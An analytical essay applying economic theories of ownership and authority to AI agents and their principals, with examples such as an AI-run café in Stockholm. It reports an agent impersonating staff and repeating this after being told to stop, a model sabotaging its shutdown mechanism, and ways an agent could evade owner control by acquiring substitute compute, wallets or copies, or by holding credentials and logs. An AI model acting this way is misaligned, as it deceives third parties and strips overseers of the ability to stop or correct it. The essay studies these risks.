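# Does owning the compute, money, legal identity and physical assets that AI agents need keep their principals in control?

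## What AI agents need and who owns it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools, accounts or machines to take actions over many steps on behalf of a person or organization, called its principal. Some agents now spend money. Shao (2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* that companies can give agents a budget and a set of rules and let them choose and buy software on Amazon's cloud marketplace. The company owns the budget, and the agent owns nothing. Economists have long argued that whoever owns the assets a job requires keeps some authority over whoever does the job. If that carries over to AI agents, a company that has handed its purchasing to an unreliable agent can still take its assets back.

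Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents by giving them real money, signed the lease for the Andon Café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, in charge. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Mona arranged contracts for electricity and internet, secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers for daily bread orders. Mona also took on obligations to customers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes a customer who paid $952 for 300 free-coffee codes and a start-up that paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months. Since then, most days have brought fewer than ten purchases, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), and on many of those days the fees for running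 the model match or exceed the takings.

### The inventory

Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, ran an earlier shop with Andon Labs and published instructions for it that list most of what the agent needed. They include an opening balance, an email address, the addresses of a storeroom and a vending machine, and the hourly fee for physical work by Andon Labs' staff. The agent also needed a model, which consists of weights (the numbers that training produces), and compute (processors and time on them) to run it.

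Several parties hold these assets. The vendor is the company that trains a model and supplies access to it. The deployer is the organization that puts the agent to work. At the café, Andon Labs is both the deployer and the principal. Withdrawal means cutting an agent off from an asset, and its effect depends a lot on which asset it is.

| What the agent needs | Who normally owns or controls it | What withdrawal does to the agent |
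|---|---|---|
| Weights | The vendor; for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, every holder of a copy | It stops, unless the deployer can switch to another model. Nobody can call back downloaded copies |
| Compute | A cloud host or the vendor, sometimes the deployer | It stops at once, though its saved files survive |
| Electricity | A utility, by way of whoever runs the data centre | It stops when batteries and generators run down, and so does every other program in the building |
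| Network access | A telecoms company or cloud host | It may keep running, but can neither read messages nor send orders |
| Credentials, such as passwords and keys | Whoever issues them: deployer, vendor, bank or online service | It loses one service and keeps the rest |
| Money | The deployer, through a bank that can freeze the account | It keeps running but cannot pay; suppliers who give credit may still deliver |
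| A legal entity to contract through | The deployer's shareholders; the state keeps the register | It loses the authority to make new contracts, while old ones still bind the company |
| Premises and machines | A landlord or the deployer | It can plan and write, but has no shop, till or oven |

Only the loss of weights, compute or electricity stops the agent itself. Taking away anything else leaves it running but able to do less. The café also depends on permits and baristas, which nobody owns in the ordinary sense. The city grants the permits and can revoke them, and the baristas work under contracts with Andon Labs. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs, not the agent, formally employs the staff of Andon Market, the company's shop in San Francisco.

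People use the word "owner" loosely for such businesses. Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and lists its agent, Luna, as the owner, and Luna claimed in an interview with Sherwood News to "own and operate" it. But Andon Labs' founders signed the lease, as Leib (2026) reports in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, and Andon Labs gave Luna a budget and a corporate card, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). This arrangement has a legal reason. Firms register with a state so that they can sue and be sued, and Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that no comparable system of identity and registration exists for AI agents. Unless lawmakers grant agents legal personhood, the capacity to own property and make contracts in one's own name, they must trade through somebody else.

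An agent is rarely under one party's sole control. *AI Agents are not ready* lists an agent's user, model provider, platform and tools as joint controllers, each with its own interests. The model provider can stop the agent by cutting off the model, whether or not the deployer agrees. This gives the provider leverage over the agent but does not protect the deployer, who may lose money if the cut-off comes at the wrong moment.

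### Agency loss and the floor

Delegation creates agency costs even between people. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling defined these costs in 1976 as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding (giving assurances of good conduct), and the residual loss that remains because their interests diverge (TheoryHub, *Agency costs*). Agency loss is a narrower term, close to residual loss, for what a principal loses because the agent doesn't act as the principal would wish. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses the term in much this way for AI, to mean the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system does, and attributes the gap to agents that hide goals of their own.

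The café's agent bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that the menu didn't use. It also placed ten orders with one supplier within 48 hours, wasting $106 in delivery fees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed the ordering problems to the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When old orders drop out of that window, the agent no longer takes them into account. None of these mistakes requires hidden goals, so agency loss, as used here, covers incompetence as well as disloyalty. Better instructions would reduce agency loss but not eliminate it. Hadfield and Koh compare specifying an AI system's goals to writing a contract that cannot provide for every case. In the cases left open, the agent may do something its principal never wanted.

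An owner can withdraw a resource from an agent even if the agent ignores instructions. Mona wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, PYMNTS reports, it did the same under another colleague's name. Closing the email account would have stopped the messages from it whether or not the agent agreed. It would also have stopped the bread orders, if they went through the same account, so withdrawing a resource can stop useful work along with the harm.

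Even so, the option to withdraw assets has value. Suppose a business would be worth 100 to its owner if the agent did everything right, and the owner could shut it down today and keep 40. The owner can then secure at least 40 whatever the agent does, so the agency loss, meaning the value lost through the agent's conduct, is at most 60. The question is whether ownership really guarantees such a minimum.

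Withdrawing an agent's resources limits the owner's losses only if the owner acts in time, because it doesn't recover what the agent has already spent. By 11 May 2026, about a month after the café opened, less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the difference went on one-time set-up costs, so not all of it counts as agency loss, but withdrawal would not have recovered it. Outstanding commitments can add to the loss. If Andon Labs switched Mona off tomorrow, it would still owe a coffee to everyone with an unused code. At the San Francisco shop, the three-year lease costs around $7,500 a month, or some $270,000 in all, while the agent had spent about $15,000 on stock by late April. The founders took on that lease themselves, but an agent with authority to sign for the company could take on another, and a cap on the agent's bank balance would not limit what the company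 then owed.

Economists have studied unreliable agents for decades, but researchers disagree about how bad agency loss from AI could become. The AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined automated systems failing together, beyond recovery, with an automated corporation that might "just take the money and run". In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that this fear does not fit the literature on agency failures, in which agents who know or do things that others cannot see earn "agency rents", a premium over what the work would otherwise pay. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, doubted that these findings transfer to AI, since the models are brittle and seldom include an agent more intelligent than its principal. They still thought rents worth studying, as a means by which AI agents might accumulate wealth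 and influence. Using ownership to cap agency loss would avoid much of this dispute, because an owner can stop a server without knowing what the agent knows, provided that the owner can reach the server and can bear the consequences of stopping it.

### Operating, guarding and substituting

An owner's position weakens when the agent operates the asset. Andon Labs could close every supplier account at the café, but the agent opened those accounts, places the orders and deals with the staff. Anyone who took over would first have to find out what the agent had arranged, and its memory of its orders is unreliable. The owner can still withdraw the assets, but loses more by doing so because the business is worth less without the agent that runs it. This effect can be small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a vending business in which agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers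 for seven machines, but people did the restocking and so knew where everything was.

An owner may be unable to withdraw an asset that an AI agent guards, because the agent controls access to the off switch. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism meant to turn it off. An agent needs access to such a mechanism to sabotage it, and firms have a reason to grant that access because some cheating by AI agents may be too fast or too subtle for people to detect, which makes other AI agents the natural monitors. If those monitors also keep the logs, they may be able to erase or falsify the records an owner needs to know when to act.

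A refusal alone is much less serious. Lichtenberg reports that when a *Fortune* journalist asked Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, to terminate itself and return control to a human, it declined. The journalist was a customer, so the agent's owner may have wanted it to refuse. In any case, anyone who can stop the program from outside can still do so after it refuses.

Withdrawing a resource can also make no difference because the agent has obtained a substitute. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start from an agent whose sponsor supplies its accounts, compute and means of payment. Stopping the process or revoking the credentials halts it. They then imagine an agent that earns its own running costs and keeps the proceeds in a cryptocurrency wallet whose key it holds. Its sponsor can no longer stop it by cutting off its money. Its host can still shut it down however much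 money it has, so the agent's next step would be to rent a second server and start a copy there.

To escape control, an agent must replace every asset it cannot do without. As long as one of those assets has no substitute, whoever owns it keeps control of the agent. That owner may be a cloud company that has never heard of the principal, so the principal can lose control even when the agent has not escaped. Mona is far from escaping, because its model fees use up its revenue and it has no substitute for its owner's money.

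### Losses that fall on others

The cap, where it holds, limits the owner's losses but not the harm to anyone else. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected to the café because suppliers had to fix mistakes that no human had checked, and the police spent time on poor diagrams the agent had sent them. Switching the agent off does not give them back that time. Willison wanted human operators to stay in the loop for any outbound action that affects other people. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, raised a more serious possibility when he asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning.

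Liability law can make owners pay for some, but not all, of the injuries their AI agents cause to outsiders. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) analyses this liability when people delegate tasks to agents. Hadfield and Koh explain that under ordinary agency rules a principal is liable for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority, and that few legal regimes hold people responsible for what they could neither foresee nor control. When the owner is liable, damages can exceed the value of everything the agent held. Shareholders of a limited company, however, normally lose no more than they invested, so the injured party bears any damages the company cannot pay.

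### What different kinds of evidence can show

Economic theory can partly answer whether ownership limits agency loss. Models can show when the right to take assets away should give its holder leverage, given assumptions about what each side could do alone, but not whether those assumptions fit AI agents. There are historical cases of owners who let others run or guard their property, with outcomes that took decades to unfold, but those stewards and soldiers had ambitions and legal rights that software may lack. Statutes and court rulings determine what an agent may legally hold or sign, but an agent with the right password can move assets it has no legal right to move.

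Contracts between vendors and deployers, and the disputes that follow, show who can cut off whom when the owners of different assets disagree. Payment records provide evidence about substitution. They can establish that a wallet pays for services, but seldom whether a person or a program controls its key. Surveys of data centres, power supplies and machines provide evidence about operating and guarding, because they record where people still do the work and control access. Experiments can test whether an agent can earn enough to cover its costs or find its own compute, under conditions the experimenter has chosen. Incident reports describe real deployments and can prove that an agent used an asset without permission, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, since companies decide for themselves much of what they disclose.

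## The economic model in which ownership gives authority

The claim that owners keep authority over whoever uses their assets rests largely on two papers in the *Journal of Political Economy*. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked what a company gains by buying its supplier instead of signing a contract with it. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extended the answer to employees, who own none of the assets they work with. Economists call the result the property rights theory of the firm. The argument depends on facts about people that may not hold for software.

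### Gaps in contracts

Contracts are incomplete because nobody can write down what each side must do in every circumstance that might arise. In Grossman and Hart's simplest example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a certain number of copies of a book. New information then makes a second print run profitable, but the contract has no provision for one. Whoever owns the press decides whether to use it for the second run. Grossman and Hart call the right to decide how an asset is used where no contract settles it a residual right of control, and they define owning an asset as holding these rights. The publisher could have bought the specific right to a second run in advance, but if there are hundreds of such possibilities, it may be cheaper to buy the press.

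The gaps in a contract matter because people commit effort and money before they know how the other side will use those gaps. In the model, the parties first settle who owns what. Each then makes investments that no contract can cover, either because they are too complex to describe or because a court could not verify them (a manager's effort in setting up a well-run firm, for instance). Later, once it is clear what needs deciding, the two sides bargain. They always reach a deal, because bargaining costs nothing and both have the same information, and they split the gain equally. The second print run therefore goes ahead whoever owns the press, and ownership affects only the price, because a printer who owns the press can threaten to refuse.

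This threat creates the problem of hold-up. Once one side has sunk money into a relationship, the other can demand part of the return as the price of cooperating, and anyone who foresees this will invest less. Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, sets out a compact version. Suppose that an investment of x yields u(x) if the two sides deal, and v(x) if they fall out and the investor leaves with whatever assets he owns. He then invests up to the point where

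½u′(x) + ½v′(x) = 1

in which u′ and v′ are the returns on the last dollar invested. It would be best for the two sides together if he continued until u′(x) = 1. He stops too early, because his investment is worth less outside the relationship than inside it. Giving him more assets raises v′ and brings him closer to the right amount, but those assets have to come from the other side, which then invests less. Half the weight in his calculation falls on a breakdown that never happens.

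### From control of things to authority over people

Hart and Moore define ownership solely as the right to exclude others from using an asset. They illustrate its effects with a luxury yacht, a chef, a skipper and a tycoon who entertains on board. It would cost the chef 100 to learn a cuisine that the tycoon would value at 240. Nobody else wants the service, there are no other yachts nearby, and the skipper is easy to replace.

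If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon to earn anything from his new skill. A three-way split gives him 80, which is less than the training cost, so he doesn't train. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain only with the tycoon. He gets 120, which is more than the training cost, so he trains. The chef does what the tycoon wants without being ordered to, because the tycoon will later decide whether the chef has a galley to cook in.

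In this theory, authority over people comes from control over assets. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that employers have no special power to command. An employer can dismiss a worker who refuses an instruction, just as a shopper can "fire" a grocer by going to another shop. Hart and Moore accept that the sanction is the same but reply that its consequences differ. The manager of a grocery will follow an employer's wishes more readily than a customer's, because the manager's future livelihood depends on assets the employer controls. Without such assets, they write, it is unclear what a boss would have authority over, since nobody can own another person's skills "in the absence of slavery".

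### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much this protects an owner. Suppose an owner and an agent can produce 100 together. If the relationship ends, the owner can still get 60 from the assets, perhaps by running them with someone else, and the agent gets nothing. These fallbacks are their outside options. Together they produce 40 more than they would get apart, and they split that gain equally, so the owner gets 80 and the agent gets 20.

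Now suppose the agent finds other assets, which would be worth 30 to it if it left. The gain from staying together falls to 10, and the split becomes 65 for the owner and 35 for the agent. Finally, suppose the owner has forgotten how to run the business and would get only 10 alone.

| Situation | Owner alone | Agent alone | Gain from dealing | Owner gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent depends on the owner's assets | 60 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
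| The agent has found assets worth 30 to it | 60 | 30 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| The owner can also no longer manage alone | 10 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 60 |

The owner holds the same legal title to the assets in every row, but the least the owner can secure by withdrawing them, whatever the agent does, falls from 60 to 10. This minimum is the owner's floor, and it equals the owner's outside option. Title helps to secure the floor only to the extent that the owner can do something with the assets once the agent has gone.

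The agent's own assets reduce the owner's share by 15 in the second row, because the agent can now drive a harder bargain, but they leave the owner's fallback at 60. An owner who dislikes the new terms can still refuse them and take 60. Even without assets of its own, the agent would gain if the owner's fallback fell. If that fallback dropped to 10 and the agent alone would still get nothing, the owner would get 55 and the agent 45, more than double the agent's original share.

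The equal split is an assumption, and the shares depend heavily on it. Moore cites 1998 work by de Meza and Lockwood, which found that the theory's predictions can change radically under a different bargaining game, in which a fallback matters only if somebody would really use it. Two equally patient parties would then halve the 100 unless one of them could do better by leaving. An owner with a fallback of 60 would get 60 instead of 80. An owner with a fallback of 10, facing an agent with a fallback of 30, would get 50 instead of 40. In both games, no owner has to accept less than it could get alone. That minimum is therefore safer to apply to AI agents than any prediction about how the rest is divided.

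### Incentive and incapacitation

Exclusion protects an owner in two ways. The prospect of losing access gives a worker a reason to behave well (exclusion as incentive), and actually losing access stops the worker from doing anything more with the asset (exclusion as incapacitation). Economists have seldom needed to separate the two because human workers are subject to both. A tycoon who bans a chef from the yacht stops him from cooking there, but Hart and Moore's argument is only about the incentive, and nobody in their example is actually excluded.

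The incentive works only on someone who has something to lose, expects to lose it, and can tell what conduct would prevent the loss. Most employees meet these conditions because they need the income. An AI agent may have no use for income. The agent that runs the café in Stockholm draws no wage and has no rent to pay. If Andon Labs excluded the agent by closing its accounts, the agent could no longer run the café, but this would not necessarily penalize it.

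An AI agent may still have something to lose. If its training has given it a goal, such as keeping a café stocked, it needs the supplier accounts to reach that goal, and the prospect of losing them could influence what it does. How it would react is much harder to predict. It might follow its instructions more carefully, hide its mistakes, or make the accounts impossible to close. Employees sometimes do these things too, but employers have long experience of what people fear losing and how they react. They have no comparable experience with AI agents, and a new model may react differently from the last one.

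Incapacitation doesn't depend on the agent's motives, but unlike an incentive, it has no effect until the owner acts. It also fails if the agent has a substitute for the asset the owner withholds, which is why Hart and Moore had to assume in their yacht example that no other yachts were nearby.

In the worked example, an AI agent with no interest in money would not bargain for its 20, although its vendor would still charge the owner. Leaving that charge aside, the owner could keep the whole 100 if the agent worked well and fall back on 60 if it did not. But the owner would lack the theory's reason for expecting good work. The fallback carries over to AI agents, but good conduct would have to come from something else, such as training.

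The incentive may also work on the model's vendor, which is a company and does want to be paid. A deployer that threatens to take its business elsewhere gives the vendor a reason to supply a better-behaved model. Hart and Moore's comparison of employment with outside contracting suggests that this threat is blunt, because a firm's owner can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, while a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. A deployer that rents a model is in the customer's position. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, apply the same theory to agents that operate users' accounts on a platform, where the platform's veto weakens the joint fallback of the user and the agent's provider.

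A more basic question is whether the theory should treat an AI agent as an asset or as a person. *Endogenous Firm Ownership in General Equilibrium* (Gans, 2025) restates the usual distinction. Owners can withdraw assets from other people's use, but they have no such control over people, whose skills are inalienable, and must induce them to work. An AI agent's skills are in its weights, which a company can own, copy, sell or delete. On a strict reading, the agent is therefore an asset, and only the people and companies around it bargain.

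That reading is right about stopping the agent, which is an asset that somebody can switch off. It is less helpful about getting good work out of the agent. Owning the weights gives the owner the right to run and retrain a model but doesn't guarantee what the model will then do, and a deployer that rents the model doesn't even have the right to retrain it unless the vendor grants one. In this respect, the agent resembles a worker whose conduct the owner cannot fully specify.

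### Alignment as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this literature to AI by comparing reward functions to contracts. A reward function assigns a value to each action an AI system can take in each situation during training. Some of those values will be wrong. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle the targets that earned points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such errors are as routine and unavoidable as gaps in contracts, and have similar causes. People cannot think of everything, careful design takes a lot of work, and some of what people care about is too hard to describe or measure.

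Human agents often fill gaps in their contracts sensibly. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract doesn't mention, because she expects to pay for the damage, lose work or feel ashamed if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that penalties imposed from outside, such as damages or a loss of future business, seem hard to apply to AI. Dismissal is also such a penalty, so their observation supports the doubt that exclusion would work as an incentive for AI agents. They propose instead to build systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn and rate those actions lower. This remedy would operate inside the system and would not depend on ownership.

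They do use the property rights theory, but for another purpose. One of its standard results is that ownership should go to the party whose uncontractible decisions matter most to joint profit. If that party is the agent, it may be best to "sell the firm to the agent". For AI, they interpret this as advice about rewards. An owner's reward is the profit that the asset generates, so "selling" a social network to the system that tags its photographs would mean training the system on the network's overall results, including advertising revenue and bad publicity, as well as on the accuracy of the tags. Legal ownership would not change. If this worked, the agent would serve its owner better without any threat of exclusion, but the owner's floor would stay the same.

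Hart and Moore prove that, to maximise joint profit, a person who is indispensable to an asset should own it. Taken literally, this result would also favour ownership by an indispensable AI agent, if the agent counts as a party and its gains count as part of the profit. The theory explains why owners have leverage, but a case for leaving that leverage with people needs a further premise, for example that the agent's gains don't count or that its mistakes would be too damaging.

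Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider systems that might resist being changed or shut down, which they call strongly strategic. They call the lessons for these systems speculative, because nobody knows how or whether such systems will develop. When the parties to a contract discover that its terms were mistaken, one may have to pay the other to accept new ones, and the old terms determine the price. The designers of a powerful AI system could likewise have to "buy out" the reward they first gave it. In the terms of the worked example, a system that can block its own shutdown lowers its owner's fallback, and this alone would improve the system's bargaining position.

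Lawyers have since taken up the comparison. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) treats alignment as both an economic principal-agent problem and a matter of agency law, and emphasises that principals can tighten their control only so far before delegating stops being useful. The same trade-off applies to the owner's fallback if it stops using the agent. The owner could keep that fallback high by having staff shadow everything the agent does, but it would then be paying for the work twice.

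### Knowledge that an owner can own

In the last row of the table, the owner's fallback fell because the owner no longer knew how to run the business. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) is about this kind of know-how. It starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument against central planning, that much of the knowledge good decisions require is local and no planner could ever collect it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what happens to ownership if AI can collect that knowledge.

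The model has two kinds of asset, illustrated here with a chain of cafés. The tangible asset is the shop and its ovens, and the information asset is the local manager's knowledge of what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Neither is worth anything without the other. While the knowledge is only in the manager's head, it is inalienable, meaning that nobody else can own it. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning the shop and ovens, because it couldn't use them without the manager. The manager also has less reason to learn about the neighbourhood if someone else can take the shop and ovens away. The manager should therefore own them as well as the knowledge.

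The result changes once software can record the manager's knowledge in a form that headquarters can own and use. The ovens and the knowledge can now move to the centre together. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central ownership produces more in total whenever

λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is the factor by which coordination from the centre multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α is the fraction of that return which the manager could obtain alone. If managers could achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination would be enough. If they could achieve half, coordination would have to multiply the return by more than 2.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also win when it fails.

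Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) presented a simpler version in slides with the same title, with one entrepreneur, one headquarters and one asset of each kind. The earlier numbers fit this version. Suppose the two parties produce 100 together, and either could get 60 alone with both the oven and the knowledge but nothing with just one of them. If the entrepreneur owns both, headquarters gets 20. If headquarters owns the oven and the entrepreneur has the knowledge, neither has a fallback and they get 50 each. If headquarters owns both, it gets 80. Even with secure legal title to the oven, headquarters has no fallback until it also has the knowledge.

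The idea that knowledge can be property is older than AI. Grossman and Hart pointed out that independent insurance agents own their client lists, while an insurer's employees don't. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's clearest case of centralisation comes from the 1980s, when Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a system that gave each shop a schedule for mixing dough, baking and handing out free samples. The company's co-founder said the manager's job was to carry out the plan. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite the growing share of American retail sales that goes to a few large firms, but this is weaker evidence because retail concentration has many possible causes, and they say only that it is consistent with their account.

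The model implies that an owner can be in a stronger position with an AI agent than with a human manager, whose knowledge leaves with them. Much of what an agent has learned about a business is in messages, order histories and saved files, which the owner can copy. If the café's owner can give those records to a replacement, the café's fallback is closer to 60 than to 10. If the records are in accounts that only the agent can open, or in a form that nobody else can interpret, the owner doesn't have the knowledge even though it is codified.

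Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect people to have less bargaining power and weaker reasons to acquire skills as knowledge moves to the centre. They are concerned about education and democracy, but owners should worry too, because an owner that withdraws an AI agent may need people who can do the work. They also note that contracts among AI agents would themselves be incomplete, so agents might need residual rights of control to deal with unforeseen events, especially when a decision can't wait for a message from the centre. An owner that grants these rights gives away part of what this theory means by ownership.

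### What the model assumes

The theory assumes that courts enforce ownership. Hart and Moore assume that the parties can enforce whatever pattern of control they agree on and cannot secretly transfer assets to each other. Moore describes the society in the model as "legally structured". *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* criticises theorists of this school for implicitly assuming that residual rights are perfectly enforced, when measuring and protecting what one owns is costly in practice. A court may take years to order the return of money that an agent has moved, and by then the money may be impossible to recover.

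Withdrawal also has to be possible. Grossman and Hart assume that carrying out an owner's decision takes no special skill, and that so many subordinates are available that none of them can refuse. This is reasonable for a printing press, but less so for an AI agent that can only be replaced by copies of the same model, because a fault or hidden goal in one copy is likely to be in the others. Speed can also prevent withdrawal. *Governing AI Agents* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before the action is complete.

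Both sides must know the payoffs. Grossman and Hart assume the payoffs are common knowledge, which is why bargaining in their model never fails. Suppose the owner in the last row of the table still believes it could get 60 alone. It will reject an offer of 40, withdraw the assets and end up with 10. An owner who has not run its own business for some years could easily make this mistake. Such an owner may also have the right to decide without knowing enough to use it, which economists call formal authority without real authority.

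The assumption in Hart and Moore's model that matters most for AI agents is also the least obvious. The model assumes that an agent's investment affects only what groups that include the agent can produce, and Moore states that the assets are unchanged when the two sides part. The agent can therefore make itself more useful, but it cannot reduce the 60 that the owner would get alone. A real agent that chooses the suppliers, keeps the records and sets the passwords can reduce that 60 to 10 without acquiring title to anything.

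## Theories of why an owner can lose control of what it owns

The property rights theory assumes that owners can use their assets and keep other people from using them. Several economists have studied what happens when owners can't, and their differing explanations are easier to compare on a single case. Suppose a company owns its servers and gives an AI agent administrator credentials, meaning passwords and keys that let the agent install software, create and delete accounts, change permissions and erase logs. The company still has title to every machine, and with it residual control.

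### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal hires an agent to look into several possible projects, of which at most one will go ahead. The projects look alike at first, and at least one would do enough damage that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. The principal and the agent each try to find out what the projects are worth. The principal has probability E of learning the worth of every project and otherwise learns nothing. The same is true of the agent, with probability e.

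An informed principal picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite. That project is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely their interests agree. She approves the proposal without being able to judge it, because αB is more than she would get by doing nothing. The agent then has real authority but no formal authority.

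How much is the formal right worth to her? If she keeps it, she can expect EB + (1 − E)eαB, less the cost of her own research. If she gives it away for good, an informed agent always gets his way, and she can expect eαB + (1 − e)EB, less the same cost. For given levels of knowledge, the difference is

Ee(1 − α)B

so the right to decide matters only when both sides are informed and they disagree. Take a project worth 100 to the principal, an agent whose favourite is worth 60 to her, and a 90% chance that the agent is informed. If she is informed half the time, keeping the right is worth 18 to her. If she is informed 5% of the time, it is worth 1.8.

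The company with the servers can easily end up near the lower figure. It has the right to order the agent to reverse any change, but staff who don't know why the agent opened a network port or moved a database will probably let the change stand. Aghion and Tirole identify conditions that make this more likely. A superior with many subordinates studies each one's proposals less, and she spends less time investigating a decision before approving it if the decision will soon lose its value. An agent that makes hundreds of small changes a day creates both conditions.

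A subordinate may also prefer to keep his superior ignorant. In the model, he gains from informing her only if the share of his maximum benefit that he would get from her favourite project is greater than his own chance of being informed. A subordinate who is informed 90% of the time would stay silent unless her favourite project gave him more than 90% of the benefit he would get from his own. This applies to an AI agent only if it has acquired goals of its own in training. But logs too long for anyone to read also leave the owner ignorant, whatever the agent's goals.

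A superior's ignorance can help when subordinates are human, because people put less effort into proposals that they expect somebody to overrule. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organizations keep their managers somewhat overloaded, which makes a promise not to interfere credible. This argument for checking less is much weaker for AI agents, which have no obvious reason to work less when their owner checks more. Even among people, it applies to initiative and not to misconduct. Aghion and Tirole accept that closer checking improves behaviour when everyone knows in advance which acts are wrong, as with embezzlement.

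In this model, a principal who keeps formal authority can recover control as soon as she knows enough to use it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) go further in *Informal Authority in Organizations* and assert that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so delegation within a firm is only a promise. That assumption can be false when an agent has administrator credentials. If the agent can delete its owner's accounts, the company could be in the same position as a principal who had permanently given away the right to decide, even though the company never agreed to that.

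### Access to a critical resource

A firm's most valuable resource may be an idea, a set of clients or a method, and courts have trouble enforcing ownership of such things. Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argued in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) that firms give people power by regulating their access to critical resources, and that this can work better than giving them ownership. Access is the ability to use or work with a resource. The power it gives people depends more than an owner's power does on whether they make the right investment, such as learning to use the resource well. Ownership can also weaken their incentive to specialize.

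Access also endangers the owner. *The Firm as a Dedicated Hierarchy* (Rajan and Zingales, 2000) illustrates this with a watchmaker who has a superior technique. Her town has room for only one watch business, and the team that produces the most will survive. She and the managers she trains can each produce 1 unit. A manager who copies her technique and leaves can produce only 0.75 units, because he has not seen all of it.

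Suppose two managers, Ram and Pietro, both report directly to the owner, and each keeps half of what he makes. They can work together only through her, so a manager who left would have to compete alone, with 0.75 against her 1. Both stay because either would lose that competition.

Now suppose that Ram reports to Pietro, and only Pietro sees the technique. Ram has learned to work with Pietro and is useless without him. If Pietro stays, he keeps half of his own output and half of what Ram passes up, which comes to 0.75. If he leaves, Ram has to follow, and together they make 1.5, which is more than the watchmaker's 1. Pietro keeps 1.125 of that after paying Ram, so he leaves. The watchmaker has the same title to her business in both arrangements, and the outcome depends on who reports to whom and how much of the technique a manager can copy. If Pietro could copy less than half of it, he would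 stay.

An agent with administrator credentials resembles Pietro if the company's staff and other software can reach the servers only through accounts and tools that the agent set up. Its position is stronger than Pietro's because a copied database is as good as the original. But it is also weaker because the agent cannot copy the machines, and the files are useless to it without somewhere to run. The owner's control therefore depends on how easily the agent could obtain other machines.

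Rajan and Zingales argue in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* that plant and equipment used to tie human managers to a company in a similar way, because the managers could not finance replacements. Once outside finance became easier to get, a group of managers could leave, raise money and buy equivalent assets. Shareholders of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi lost much of their business this way. When institutional investors moved to cut the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, he left and took many key executives and some important clients with him. The investors' legal right to cut his pay did not enable them to keep the people who preferred to work with him.

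Dividing access can help an owner keep control if those given access can't cooperate without the owner. Rajan and Zingales cite the watchmaker Abraham-Louis Breguet, who planned to split production so that no single worker could learn the whole technique. A company could likewise let one agent run its databases and another its backups, with neither able to reach the other's system. But the two agents might cooperate if they can exchange messages, and if they are copies of one model, they may share its faults.

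Rajan and Zingales also describe a watchmaker who wins a manager's loyalty over time. She hires Pietro alone, waits until he has made the effort to learn to work with her, and only then puts Ram under him. If copying is hard enough, Pietro now earns more by staying. Companies that widen an AI agent's permissions after a few months of good work seem to follow the same plan, but the agent has made no such effort and may have no interest in what it earns. Those months are evidence of how the agent behaves with narrow permissions, but they don't give it Pietro's reason to stay loyal.

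### Legal title and the ability to use an asset

In *The property rights model*, the economist Yoram Barzel (2012) distinguishes an economic right, which is essentially the ability to enjoy a piece of property, from a legal right, which the state assigns to a person. He had earlier defined economic rights by what people "believe they can do" with an asset, whatever the law entitles them to. Economic rights are therefore a matter of degree. A company that expects to lose the use of its servers one day in ten has a weaker economic right to them than one that expects to use them every day, even if both have the same legal title.

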